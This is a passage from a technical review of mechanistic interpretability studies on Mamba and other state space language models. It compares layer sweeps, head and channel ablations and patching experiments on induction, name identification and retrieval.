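Changing A also had a slight effect through the input at B1, from a drop of 1.5 to a rise of 0.7, so some information about A must have reached B1 before layer 17. Earlier layers may therefore do a little of what a transformer's previous-token head does, but layer 17's own convolution does most of it.

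### How far the layer 17 result goes

In Wang and colleagues' results, replacing layer 12's state lowered B's logit by about 2 when the As were 64 or 128 tokens apart, two to three times as much as replacing layer 20's state. At shorter distances, the effect of replacing layer 12's state was small and changed sign. The results for layer 12 don't quite fit their description of the layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant.

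Layer 20's effect shrank steadily with distance, as expected of a memory that loses about 1 percent per token, while layer 12's effect grew, which fading cannot explain. This growth could be chance, since each figure is an average over only 128 sequences and the paper does not report how much individual sequences varied. But similar drops at the two longest distances make that less likely. Layer 12 may be a second, weaker source of B that matters mainly over long distances.

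The sweep shows which layer's state supplies B at the moment of prediction, but it cannot detect a layer that held B earlier and then passed it on. Suppose layer 5 kept B in its state for 30 tokens and then passed it to layer 17. By the time of the patch, just before A2, layer 17 would already have the correct B from the clean run. Patching layer 5 then would not change the prediction, even though induction had depended on that layer earlier.

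The sweep also misses hand-overs at A2 itself, because Wang and colleagues blocked every route through the states of other layers. If layer 12 reads out B at A2 and layer 17 writes it into its own state at the same position, this doesn't count towards layer 12's score. The scores therefore measure only a layer's direct effect, though this may include changes that pass through the gates and convolutions of later layers. Layer 12's total contribution could be larger than its score, or smaller if later layers would normally correct for it.

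The second and third steps largely rule out a hand-over from another layer to layer 17. B enters layer 17's state one token after B first appears, and it comes from the convolution's input at B1, so no other layer can have stored it for long. Wang and colleagues did not trace layers 12 and 20 in this way, so those layers could have their own copies of the same mechanism or could receive B from elsewhere.

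The sizes of the effects are less reliable than their locations. The write at B1+1 is only one part of what the state contains, so patching it should lower B's logit by about as much as patching the whole state, or by less. The drop was larger at every distance:

| Distance between the As | Whole state before A2 | Write at B1+1 | Convolution input at B1 (different B) | Convolution input at A1 (different A) |
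|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −9.65 | −9.69 | −9.11 | −8.27 |
| 16 | −8.09 | −11.25 | −15.17 | −9.44 |
| 32 | −8.73 | −16.84 | −13.95 | −11.35 |
| 64 | −10.16 | −10.64 | −13.71 | −9.07 |
| 128 | −8.44 | −9.13 | −9.50 | −8.96 |

At distances of 8, 64 and 128, the first two columns differ by less than 1, but at 32 the second is nearly twice the first. The paper does not comment on this. The experiments may have used different random sequences or allowed different routes. Either way, the table firmly supports the claim that layer 17 stores the pair at B1+1, but it does not support a precise estimate of how much of the behaviour passes through that layer.

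Such an estimate would also need a baseline. Wang and colleagues report how far B's logit fell, but not how far it started above those of the other tokens, so a drop of 9 could remove nearly all of B's lead or only part of it. They also don't report whether the replacement token's logit rose, which would show that the model had switched to the new pair instead of just losing the old one. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because a patch that only disrupted the layer should have done some damage at neighbouring positions too, and the results there were near zero.

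The patches all concern how the pair gets into memory and how long it stays there, and none changes anything at A2, where retrieval takes place. Layer 17 can read its state only through the query vector Cₜ, but what goes into that vector is unknown. It might depend only on the token at A2, or earlier layers might have prepared it, for example by marking A2 as a repeated token. Changing B cannot reveal such layers, because they would behave the same whichever token followed A1.

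The patches test whether layer 17's state is necessary, but not whether restoring it alone would recover the correct B. Layer 17 is clearly the main store of the pair in this model, but it may not be the only one.

### The name task and its three sweeps

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied indirect object identification with three names, in prompts such as "Then, Anna, Ben and Clara went to the park. Clara and Anna gave a book to". The right answer is "Ben", the only name that appears just once. They chose Mamba-370M because it was the smallest Mamba model that did well at this task, with about 96 percent accuracy. They avoided the usual two-name version because it was simple enough to give misleading results.

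Like induction, the task requires the model to copy a token from earlier in the text and carry it to the end through an SSM state, but the model finds the token differently. In induction, the current token matches an earlier copy of itself, and the answer is whatever followed that copy. Here the last token is "to", and the answer did not follow an earlier "to". The model has to keep track of the names, detect which ones recur, and output the one that doesn't. A layer that matters for this task could therefore be irrelevant to induction, even in the same model.

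The researchers ran three sweeps over the 48 layers:

| Sweep | Change to the layer | What the layer loses | Layers that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample ablation | Its input at one token comes from a prompt with a different answer | Correct information about that token | 0 and 39 |
| Layer removal | Its output is zero everywhere | Everything it does | 0 and 39 |
| Minimal mixing sets | Its convolution receives input from the other prompt at every token | The ability to move task-relevant information between tokens | 39 and 15 |

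The first sweep used 80 prompts for each of five kinds of corruption. Three kinds replaced the answer with a new name, and the other two changed which names recurred. The second sweep measured the probability of the right name relative to the other names in the original and corrupted prompts. The intact model gave the right name a relative probability of 83 percent.

For the third sweep, they started with this mixing blocked in every layer and unblocked the most helpful layers one by one, separately for each combination of prompt template and corruption. Layer 39 was always the first they unblocked, and unblocking it made a large difference. Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every final set, but layer 0 was absent from 82 percent of them.

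The sweeps disagree about layer 0 because they interfere with different things. The first two disrupt everything a layer does, including its processing of each token in place. Layer 0 is the first to process the raw tokens, and nearly every later layer uses its output, so damaging it affects the whole network. The third sweep leaves in-place processing intact unless it needs task-relevant information from other tokens. Layer 0 rarely mattered in that test, so its main role in this task must be to prepare each name in place.

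Necessity alone is therefore a poor test of a bottleneck, because removing layer 0 ruins the task even though layer 0 does not usually carry the answer from one token to another. Layer 39 passes both kinds of test. The third sweep also comes closer to a test of sufficiency than anything in the study of layer 17, because it starts with all the layers blocked and finds which ones restore the behaviour.

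Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also kept removing layers, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered accuracy least. They could remove about half of the layers before accuracy fell much, and GPT-2 small was similarly robust. Removing a single layer therefore rarely does great damage, which makes the result for layer 39 more striking. This robustness also means that many layers could contribute something that a sweep over single layers would miss.

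### Inside layer 39

To find where the names enter layer 39's state, the researchers first compared each token's contribution to the state with the state at other positions. The contributions that persisted came from the token immediately after each name. This comparison involves no intervention, and the researchers warn against relying on it.

Patching single slices of layer 39's convolution showed that the slice for the previous token had a large effect at the token after a name. This is firmer evidence that layer 39's own convolution, not an earlier layer, moves the names forward. An automatic search for important connections later picked out the same slices.

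The researchers then tried to overwrite one name with another. For each name in each of the five name positions, they took the input to layer 39's state one token after the name and averaged it over 50 to 100 examples. To turn "John" into "Mary", they subtracted the average for "John" from that input and added the average for "Mary". In more than 95 percent of cases, the logit of the new name then exceeded that of the original answer. Replacing the input with the average for the new name worked less well.

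This is strong evidence about where the name is stored, because the edit left the name's own position untouched. If layer 39 had also relied on a copy there, the old name should often have scored higher than the new one. The experiment also shows that layer 39 represents names in a simple way, since adding and subtracting fixed vectors is enough to exchange them. However, the success rate only compares two names and does not measure how often the new name became the model's top prediction.

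Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable. Those from the fourth and fifth positions, where names appear for the second time, were much less compatible with the rest. Layer 39 therefore receives different input for a repeated name than for a new one. Its convolution is unlikely to explain the difference, because it reaches back only two tokens in this model. Its window includes the word after each name, but that word also varies among the first three positions, where the averages worked equally well. Some earlier layer must have compared the names and marked the repeated ones.

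Layer 15 is a natural candidate for further study, since the minimal sets always needed it alongside layer 39. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest this but did not test what the layer does. Their gradient-based search for connections also picked out several layers between 28 and 34 that pass information about the repeated names to one another.

Layer 39's output appears to matter only at the last token of the prompt. Patching it had an effect at that token and no other. In the circuit found by the automatic search, removing all the layer's outgoing connections at other tokens lowered accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 percent.

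In that circuit, 34 of the 39 layers before layer 39 send it information at all five name positions. After layer 40, no layer receives anything at those positions from the token embeddings or from layer 0. The names thus stay at their own positions through most of the network, and many layers modify them there before layer 39 brings them together at the end of the prompt.

Layer 39 is therefore a bottleneck for one step, the transfer of the names to the last token. Other parts of the task happen elsewhere, since detecting which names recur requires mixing between tokens in earlier layers, and some later layers process the result. The evidence for the transfer step is better than the evidence for layer 17 in induction, because it includes tests in both directions and a successful edit.

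### Writing one position late

Both studies found that Mamba stores information one token after it appears. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif, and they saw it again when they gave Mamba-130M the name task. The small models from *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* mostly show the same delay:

| Study | Model and task | Where the information enters the state |
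|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba-130M, induction | One token after B |
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba-130M, names | One token after each name |
| Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | Mamba-370M, names | One token after each name |
| Arora and colleagues | Ten small models, recall | One token after the value in nine models, at the value in one |
| Koren and colleagues | Simplified layers with a two-token convolution, recall | At the value |

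The two pretrained models share developers and training text, so they are not fully independent cases. The delay is unlikely to be a quirk of that text, because nine of the ten small models also showed it, and they trained only on artificial lists. The exception performed recall in its second layer, while the other nine did so in their first.

Induction does not require the delay. Small models trained on artificial tasks, including the simplified layers of Koren and colleagues, learn recall with a two-token convolution, which can join A and B only at B1. But no published study appears to have trained a language model of Mamba-130M's size with a two-token convolution and checked where it stores the pair.

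Even if the delay is unnecessary, something in training seems to favour writing at B1+1. A four-token convolution allows three positions, and if each model settled on one of them independently and with equal probability, the chance of nine or more of ten models writing at B1+1 would be about 1 in 2,800.

Wang and colleagues say they do not know why the delay forms or what purpose it serves, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave the question to future work. The name study provides some evidence against one possible explanation, that the delay lets the model process all the tokens of a word first. When a name had more than one token, the persistent contribution still came right after the first token, before the rest of the name.

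Another possibility is that the delay lets the layer take the content, key and query from different tokens. In Mamba-1, the convolution's output supplies the content to store, the key vector to store it under, and the query vector for reading. A layer that writes at B1+1 can take the query from the current token, the content from one token back, and the key from two tokens back. A layer that writes at B1 has to take both the content and the query from the current token. The hand-built layer does this with separate groups of channels, so using different tokens cannot be essential, but it might make the solution easier to find in training.

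This explanation is untested, and there is some evidence against it. Late writing requires a convolution of at least three tokens, so widening the convolution from two tokens to three should help noticeably if the delay is useful. In the linear-attention language model that Mongaras and Larson studied, this change lowered test loss by only 0.02, while going from one token to two lowered it by 0.20. However, overall loss could hide a larger gain in recall. A better test would compare how many pairs small Mamba models can recall with two-token and three-token convolutions.

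The dead slice in Mamba-370M means that its convolutions reach back only two tokens, so they can cover A and B together at B1 and B1+1 but not at B1+2. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the same is true of Mamba-130M. If it is, layer 17 writes at B1+1, the last position where its convolution can cover both tokens.

### A different bottleneck in the same model

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, a later study of Mamba-130M, also reports a bottleneck, but in a different layer. It identifies layer 20, mainly because of how the model uses its parameters on Wikipedia text. One measure is entropy, which is high when many parameters contribute and low when a few dominate. Entropy was 1.19 in layer 20, compared with 1.04 for layers 0 to 18 as a group and 0.92 for layer 21. Disabling parameters in layer 20 also changed the model's output probabilities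 far more than doing so in either adjacent layer, with a score of 813 compared with 1.0 for each.

This is compatible with the layer 17 result because "bottleneck" here means a layer that limits the model's performance in general. The researchers tested for this by amplifying part of the layer's activity and measuring scores on a range of benchmarks. A layer can limit general performance without storing the pair for induction, and the reverse is also possible.

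The study also never compares the two layers directly. Its statistics group layers 0 to 18 together, and its closest analysis covers only layers 19 to 21. For comparison with layer 20, the researchers amplified layers 18, 19, 21 and 22, but not layer 17. Accuracy on an instruction-following test stayed at its original 72.5 percent when they amplified layer 20 and fell to between 59 and 69 percent for the other four.

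Layer 20's smaller effect on induction does little to explain this finding. Wang and colleagues changed only the information about B stored in layer 20 and left the rest of the layer's computation intact, so the effect is weak evidence about why the layer matters for text in general.

### Larger and newer models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated either sweep on a larger or newer SSM. The layer 17 result comes from a single model with 130 million parameters, and the layer 39 result from a single model with 370 million. Nobody seems to have retrained either model from a different random initialization to see whether the same layer takes on the same role.

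Later work addresses related questions. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports interventions to localise a different phenomenon, the state sink, in Mamba-1 models with 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters and Mamba-2 models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion. Koren and colleagues tested recall in pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew, and the model with the largest state retained the most. These tests measured only the models' answers, so they do not show which layers were responsible.

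These findings may not carry over to other models. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares function-vector heads, units whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, in Mamba, Mamba-2 and hybrid models. These heads drove in-context learning in Mamba but played a much smaller part in Mamba-2. In hybrid models, the important ones were mainly in the attention layers. Learning a task from examples is not the same as induction, but the result shows that two versions of Mamba can rely on different components.

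Results from larger models so far agree only roughly with these on depth. Layer 17 is about 71 percent of the way through Mamba-130M, and layer 39 is about 81 percent of the way through Mamba-370M. In the factual-recall study by Sharma and colleagues, the SSM's effect at the end of the prompt was greatest in layers 47 to 50 of 64, or 73 to 78 percent of the way through. They patched ten layers at a time and tested facts learned in training, so their results cannot show that the 2.8-billion-parameter model has a single layer like those in the smaller models.

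## Concentrated or distributed: heads and channels in larger models

The layer sweeps narrowed the search to one layer in Mamba-130M and one in Mamba-370M, but a single Mamba-130M layer has 1,536 channels. Induction might depend almost entirely on a few of them, or it might be spread across hundreds. Researchers have studied this mostly in models with billions of parameters, by removing more and more heads or channels and measuring how quickly performance falls.

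### Three shapes of an ablation curve

Imagine three models that each answer 90 percent of recall questions correctly, on a test where guessing gives 10 percent. We remove ten heads from each model, starting with the most important:

| Heads removed | Concentrated | Distributed | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 5 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 9 | 10% | 18% | 90% |
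| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the concentrated model, removing one head eliminates induction. In the distributed model, ten heads each contribute 8 points. In the redundant model, any one of the ten heads can perform induction alone, so removing nine makes no difference.

Real curves are rarely this clean. A flat curve could also appear because the researchers removed heads the model never used for the task.

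### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied individual heads in four large models:

- Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with 32 layers
- Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model that learned to imitate Llama-3.1-8B (a form of training called distillation)
- Falcon-Mamba-7B, a Mamba-1 model with 64 layers
- Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer

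SSMs match transformers on many knowledge tests but lag behind on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In the other tests, researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each answer. In MMLU, the model has to output the letter of the right answer, so besides knowing the answer, it must retrieve the matching letter from the prompt. Bick and colleagues therefore asked whether SSMs fall short in retrieval rather than knowledge.

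They describe a retrieval mechanism with two steps:

1. A *gather head* collects the contents of a segment, such as "B. Access Point", at the segment's last token, usually a line break.
2. An *aggregate head* in a later layer compares these summaries at the end of the prompt and retrieves information from the one that fits.

Mamba layers have no attention patterns, so for the SSMs the researchers used hidden attention matrices instead. They treated each Mamba-2 head and each Mamba-1 channel as a separate head.

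### Pruned models with a few heads left

To find these heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of each model, one at a time. Scores on the knowledge tests declined steadily, but MMLU scores held up until they removed one particular layer, then dropped sharply. They kept everything up to and including that layer and called the result the minimal model. The minimal Llama still scored 66 percent on MMLU, although its average on the knowledge tests fell from about 69 to 39 percent.

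They then removed single layers from the minimal models and found that the last two were both essential for MMLU (layers 16 and 17 in Llama and Llamba, 35 and 36 in Falcon-Mamba). The match between Llama and Llamba is weak evidence of a general pattern, because Llamba learned from Llama. Falcon-Mamba is an independent case, and its critical layers are about 55 percent of the way through the network, nearer the middle than the layers that stood out in the smaller Mamba models.

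Finally, the researchers disabled all but a few heads in those two layers and left the earlier layers intact. The table gives the resulting MMLU scores, where guessing would give 25 percent:

| Heads kept in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate heads | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Aggregate heads only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Gather heads only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
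| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

The minimal Llama kept 98 percent of the full model's MMLU score with one aggregate head. Llamba needed two aggregate heads to keep 95 percent, and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86 percent. Bick and colleagues conclude that each SSM head can do less, so SSMs have to distribute the work over more heads.

The comparison is uneven because an attention head in Llama-3.1-8B outputs 128 numbers at each position, while a Mamba-1 channel outputs one. The paper's count of four sufficient Falcon-Mamba channels also covers only one of the two layers, since its table lists four in each. Still, eight channels are a tiny share of the 16,384 in those layers, so by this measure retrieval in Falcon-Mamba is at least as concentrated as in Llama.

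The scores with one type of head missing are harder to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. If retrieval needs a gather step followed by an aggregate step, neither should help without the other. Llama fits this prediction, since it drops to chance when either head is missing. Bick and colleagues describe the SSMs as falling to near chance too, but the SSMs still score 36 to 42 percent. In Falcon-Mamba, the aggregate channels alone add 10.9 points and the gather channels alone add 14.4. Together they add 27.3, only slightly more than the sum of 25.3.

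The two sets of Falcon-Mamba channels therefore seem to work largely in parallel. Earlier layers may already have gathered some of the answers, or the channels in layer 35 may themselves carry information to the end of the prompt. Llamba falls between the other two models, with separate gains of 12.4 and 8.2 points and a joint gain of 29.1 points.

A masking test supports the two-step account more directly. Bick and colleagues restricted the gather heads to moving information within a segment and to its last token, and the aggregate heads to reading from those last tokens. They report that this did not reduce MMLU accuracy in any of the three models. The masking is not quite complete in Falcon-Mamba, because its short convolutions can carry information a few positions past the edge of a segment.

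### Ablation curves of the complete models

Pruning can make a mechanism look more concentrated than it is. The minimal Llama lacks the last 14 layers and any backup heads they contained. Bick and colleagues also tested the complete model on a task that needs no knowledge. The prompt lists key-value pairs such as "scallops:84" and then asks for the value of one key. With 20 pairs, the complete Llama-3.1-8B was right 85.6 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 76 percent without the gather head and to 62 percent without the aggregate head. Both heads matter, but the model still answered most prompts correctly when either one was removed. The aggregate head became more important as the list grew.

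The result also depends on whether the prompt ends with a space. When the question ended directly after "is", removing single heads had clear effects with as few as 20 to 30 pairs. With a space after "is", similar effects appeared only with much longer lists. Bick and colleagues suspect that the extra space leads the model to spread retrieval over more heads. If so, adding one character to the prompt can shift retrieval in the same model from concentrated to distributed.

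They then ranked the heads of each model by how much the loss of each one hurt key-value retrieval, and removed them in groups of ten. In Zamba2-7B they removed only attention heads. The MMLU scores were:

| Heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Llamba-3B | Zamba2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 60.7% | 52.5% | 65.1% |
| 10 | 61.9% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 63.0% |
| 20 | 38.1% | 59.0% | 41.3% | 57.3% |
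| 30 | 38.7% | 58.1% | 41.2% | 54.0% |

Llama's score collapsed as the number of removed heads rose from 10 to 20, while Llamba-8B lost only 2.6 points after 30 were removed. Bick and colleagues interpret the slow decline as a sign of redundancy, with many weak heads together performing the function of a few strong ones. Single removals in Llamba-8B fit this view, since no head mattered far more than the rest. Removing the most important head lowered key-value accuracy to 38.2 percent, removing the next lowered it to 44.6 percent, and removing the fiftieth lowered it to 51.1 percent.

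Other results count against this reading. Removing the first ten heads from the smaller Llamba-3B lowered its score by almost 10 points, and removing more had little further effect, which is closer to a concentrated curve. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removing ten heads raised Llamba-8B's perplexity by 53 percent, compared with 22 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

The MMLU curve may also be flat because the experiment never removed the heads that matter most for MMLU. In the pruned Llamba-8B, MMLU depended on head 10 in layer 16 and heads 3 and 9 in layer 17. None of these is among the 50 heads in the published key-value ranking for that model. A fairer test would remove Llamba's heads in order of their effect on MMLU.

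The ranking printed for Llama-3.1-8B also omits both of that model's critical heads, but it may be mislabelled, because all 50 heads in it have numbers below 24 even though the model has 32 heads per layer.

### Adding and removing attention

If a few weak heads limit SSMs, replacing just those heads with attention should greatly improve their performance. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba-8B by training each Mamba-2 layer separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer. It scored 64 percent on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 percent on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67.

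They then put the original Llama layers back one at a time, without further training. Most replacements had little effect on MMLU scores or lowered them, but restoring layer 17 raised the score from 33 to 50 percent. Restoring only attention head 24 of that layer gave 44 percent, and adding head 27 brought the score to 50, the same as restoring the whole layer.

This is strong evidence that the benefit of attention is concentrated, because the swap restores performance instead of removing it. But it closes only half of the 34-point gap. The rest may come from small errors that build up across separately trained layers, or from weaker retrieval elsewhere.

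In the opposite test, on the hybrid Zamba2-7B, disabling selected attention heads lowered the model's MMLU score from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, while its knowledge scores stayed at about 70 percent. The paper gives the number of heads as six in one place and nine in another, but its detailed description lists nine, with seven in layer 47 and two in layer 59. Both layers reuse the same block of attention weights, and head 21 appears in both, so these are eight different heads at nine places in the network.

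The intervention zeroed only these nine heads' output at the last position of the prompt, so they could still gather information earlier in the text. The score lost about three quarters of its margin above chance, and the untouched SSM layers did not make up for the loss. However, Bick and colleagues chose the nine heads for their importance to MMLU and do not report the effect of zeroing the same output from nine other attention heads.

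In a follow-up, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) put the same idea to practical use by converting all but a chosen few of Llama-3.2-1B's 512 attention heads into SSM heads. The model kept 49 percent of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tests with no attention heads left, and 95 percent with the ten that mattered most for key-value retrieval. Which heads were kept mattered more than how many, since a hybrid that kept all 96 heads of layers 1, 6 and 11 reached only 82 percent.

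The SSM heads still took part in retrieval. In a hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 SSM heads, the researchers removed each head in turn. Key-value accuracy fell below 70 percent for eleven of the attention heads and five of the SSM heads. Removing one of those five, in layer 9, lowered accuracy to 1.6 percent, making it as critical as almost any attention head. Cutting each SSM state from 64 numbers to 8 also lowered key-value accuracy, from 99.3 to 90.0 percent. Attention does most of the retrieval in this hybrid, but the model also relies on at least one SSM head, whose function is unknown.

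### How close gather-and-aggregate is to induction

Gathering corresponds to the association step of induction, and aggregating to the retrieval step. In a line such as "scallops:84", the gather head brings the key and value together at the line break, and the aggregate head later reads the value. The line break comes just after the value, so the pair is stored at B1+1, the same position as in Mamba-130M.

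The tasks differ more than the steps do. In the key-value task, unlike in induction, the prompt continues after the repeated key, so the model must also carry the key forward to the last token. MMLU differs from induction even more. The right answer need not appear in the question, so there may be no repeated token to match. The letter also comes before the answer text, so a mechanism that only copied what follows a match could not find the letter.

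Bick and colleagues showed that a few heads can dominate retrieval from context in large SSMs. They did not test those heads on repeated random tokens, so it remains an assumption that the same heads produce induction behaviour.

Bick and colleagues also disagree with the early version of *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, in which Arora and colleagues concluded that SSMs retrieve values directly, without an association step. They attribute the difference to the models. Arora and colleagues trained networks of up to three layers on artificial tasks, whereas Bick and colleagues studied pretrained language models on ordinary benchmarks.

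That cannot be the whole explanation. Mamba-130M is a pretrained language model too, and its layer 17 performs both steps, joining the pair in its convolution and storing it in its state. Arora and colleagues have since found an association step in their small Mamba models as well. It is still disputed whether the two steps need separate layers, and the answer may depend on the length of the segment. A convolution over four tokens can join a key to the value right after it, but it cannot collect a long answer option unless an SSM state brings the pieces together first. Varying the distance between key and value in a pretrained Mamba would test this.

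### Repeated anchors and high-attribution channels

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested induction more directly in *Beyond Semantics*. They repeated one random token, the anchor, at regular intervals among other random tokens, and ended the sequence with it. In the pattern "lamp seven … lamp cord … lamp nine … lamp", a model with induction behaviour should favour "seven", "cord" and "nine" over the other tokens. Averaging over 5,000 random sequences removed any effect of particular words.

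All seven models tested showed this preference, including Mamba-130M and Falcon-Mamba-7B. The probabilities were small, partly because they were split among several successors. With three repeats, Mamba-130M gave each successor a probability of about 1 percent. Falcon-Mamba favoured successors from early in the sequence, while other models had different preferences.

To find the channels responsible, Bajaj and colleagues gave each channel c a score:

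score = the average over prompts of | u_c × (slope of log p(y) with respect to u_c) |

Here u_c is the channel's value in the update that the SSM block adds to the residual stream, and p(y) is the probability of a correct successor. The product estimates how much log p(y) would change if the channel were set to zero. Because of the absolute value, a channel that lowers p(y) can score as high as one that raises it. These channels appear to be dimensions of the block's output. If so, each one mixes contributions from many inner channels, each with its own memory, so a high score does not identify a particular memory.

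The researchers zeroed the highest-scoring 1, 5 or 10 percent of channels and compared the effect with that of zeroing equally many random ones. The table gives the loss in the average probability of the successors, with negative numbers for gains:

| Model | Channels removed | Loss, highest-scoring | Loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 1% | 67.8% | −91.7% |
| Mamba-130M | 5% | 98.4% | 6.2% |
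| Mamba-130M | 10% | 94.2% | 58.3% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 1% | 11.2% | 35.7% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 5% | 92.6% | 11.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 10% | 90.4% | 38.5% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1% | −17.2% | 9.6% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 5% | 68.2% | 43.2% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 10% | 96.9% | 58.9% |

Removing the highest-scoring 5 percent of channels eliminated nearly all of the recall signal in the two Mamba models, while removing a random 5 percent reduced it by about a tenth or less. At 10 percent, random removal was so damaging that the comparison is less informative. The results at 1 percent are erratic. Random removal nearly doubled the signal in Mamba-130M, and in Falcon-Mamba it did more harm than targeted removal.

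A second experiment required the model to tell similar passages apart. Five three-token episodes shared the same middle token and were separated by 200 random tokens, and the prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode. In Mamba-130M, removing the highest-scoring 5 percent of channels reduced the signal by 64.1 percent, while removing random channels reduced it by 27.3 percent. Falcon-Mamba required too much compute to test this way.

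Bajaj and colleagues conclude that a sparse set of channels supports induction-style copying, but they don't claim that these channels are equivalent to induction heads. Their set is 5 percent of the channels, far more than the eight that accounted for most of Falcon-Mamba's MMLU score in the pruning test. The channel score also ranks channels with large values higher, and zeroing those may harm any kind of prediction. The paper doesn't report general language ability after the ablations, so its results can't distinguish damage to induction from damage to the whole model. Random channels with similarly large values would have made a better control.

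RecurrentGemma is a poor test of SSMs because it is a hybrid in which about one layer in three uses attention over the most recent 2,048 tokens. The prompts of Bajaj and colleagues fit inside that window. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested whether RecurrentGemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters could find a sentence hidden in a long text. Disabling all the attention heads reduced the models' scores to zero, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. RecurrentGemma's recall may therefore come mostly from attention, and removing recurrent channels may disrupt recall by changing the input to the attention layers.

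### Channels with long memories

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, chose channels by how slowly they lose information. They gave Falcon-Mamba-7B lists of statements such as "Mike likes Todd" and prompted it to complete "Mike likes". Accuracy was highest for statements at the beginning (primacy) and end (recency) of the list, and lowest for those in the middle.

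One would expect recency from a fading memory. To explain primacy, the researchers calculated how much of the earliest input each entry in a channel's state retained at the end of the list, by multiplying the entry's survival rates from the second token onward. They counted a channel as long-memory if more than 70 percent of its entries (at least 12 of 16) kept at least 0.7 of that input. These channels were unevenly spread across the network, with the most in layer 17.

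Airlangga and colleagues then took the three layers with the most long-memory channels and set those channels' survival rates to zero at the first statement. Recall of the first statement fell sharply, but it stayed largely intact when they did the same to an equal number of random channels.

The control is weaker than it looks because most random channels lose information quickly, so by the end of the list they hold little about the first statement that the intervention could remove. The experiment confirms that early information survives in slow channels, much as Endy and colleagues found for facts about a subject, but it does not show whether a few of these channels would be enough or many are needed. In a smaller model, Mamba-1.4B, the researchers had to intervene in more layers to get a strong effect, and they suggest that its long-term memory is more spread out.

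Layer 17 of Falcon-Mamba has no special connection with layer 17 of Mamba-130M or Llama, since the three networks have 64, 24 and 32 layers. The pruning tests on Falcon-Mamba pointed to layers 35 and 36 instead. Both findings can be right, because slow fading shows where early information could persist, while the pruning tests show which layers a model needs to answer multiple-choice questions.

### A few tokens across many layers

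Retrieval can also be narrow in one dimension and broad in another. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on long phone books. The prompt named the person before the list began, so the models could in principle store only that person's number. They still did poorly on long lists, but adding the word "target" before the right entry helped greatly, more than doubling one model's accuracy on those lists.

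The researchers then ran the model on the prompt without the extra word, but replaced the step sizes at only the ten digits of the correct phone number with those from the prompt with the word. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the prompt with the word. The reverse patch removed the advantage. Enlarging the step sizes at those digits gave nearly perfect accuracy, which fits the role of step sizes in the state update.

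The patch covered ten tokens in every layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 56 layers of 128 heads, it replaced 71,680 step sizes. To see which layers mattered, Yarden and colleagues patched only the first layer, then the first two, and so on. Accuracy rose in small steps over a continuous range of early and middle layers, and no single layer accounted for most of the gain.

This is the clearest evidence of a distributed effect in a large pure SSM, but it may not apply to induction. In this experiment, the prompt identifies the entry the model will need before the list begins, and the intervention changes how strongly the model stores that entry. In induction, the model reads "A B" before anything indicates that A will return, so the step size at that point cannot depend on the later query.

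## Why a high score or a recognisable signature may not identify the component

Many of the studies of heads and channels follow the same procedure. Researchers pick out units by a signature, such as a high attribution score or a slowly fading memory, then remove them and check whether the model gets worse. Applied to induction in Mamba, the argument would run like this:

1. Certain channels respond strongly when a token repeats.
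2. Zeroing those channels makes the model worse at predicting B after A2.
3. Those channels are therefore the mechanism of induction.

Channels that respond to repeated tokens, and whose zeroing impairs induction, do not necessarily implement induction. If zeroing quite different channels did the same damage, the choice of these channels would be arbitrary. A channel can also carry several kinds of information at once, so later layers might use something other than its response to repeated tokens. And if zeroing the channels disrupts the whole model, induction will suffer whether or not they had any special part in it.

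### The state sink

The most direct test of this inference in Mamba concerns the state sink, not induction. Attention heads in transformers often give a large weight to the first token of a text, whatever it is, which researchers call an attention sink. In Mamba, some units (channels in Mamba-1, heads in Mamba-2) have unusually large step sizes at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the start-of-text marker.

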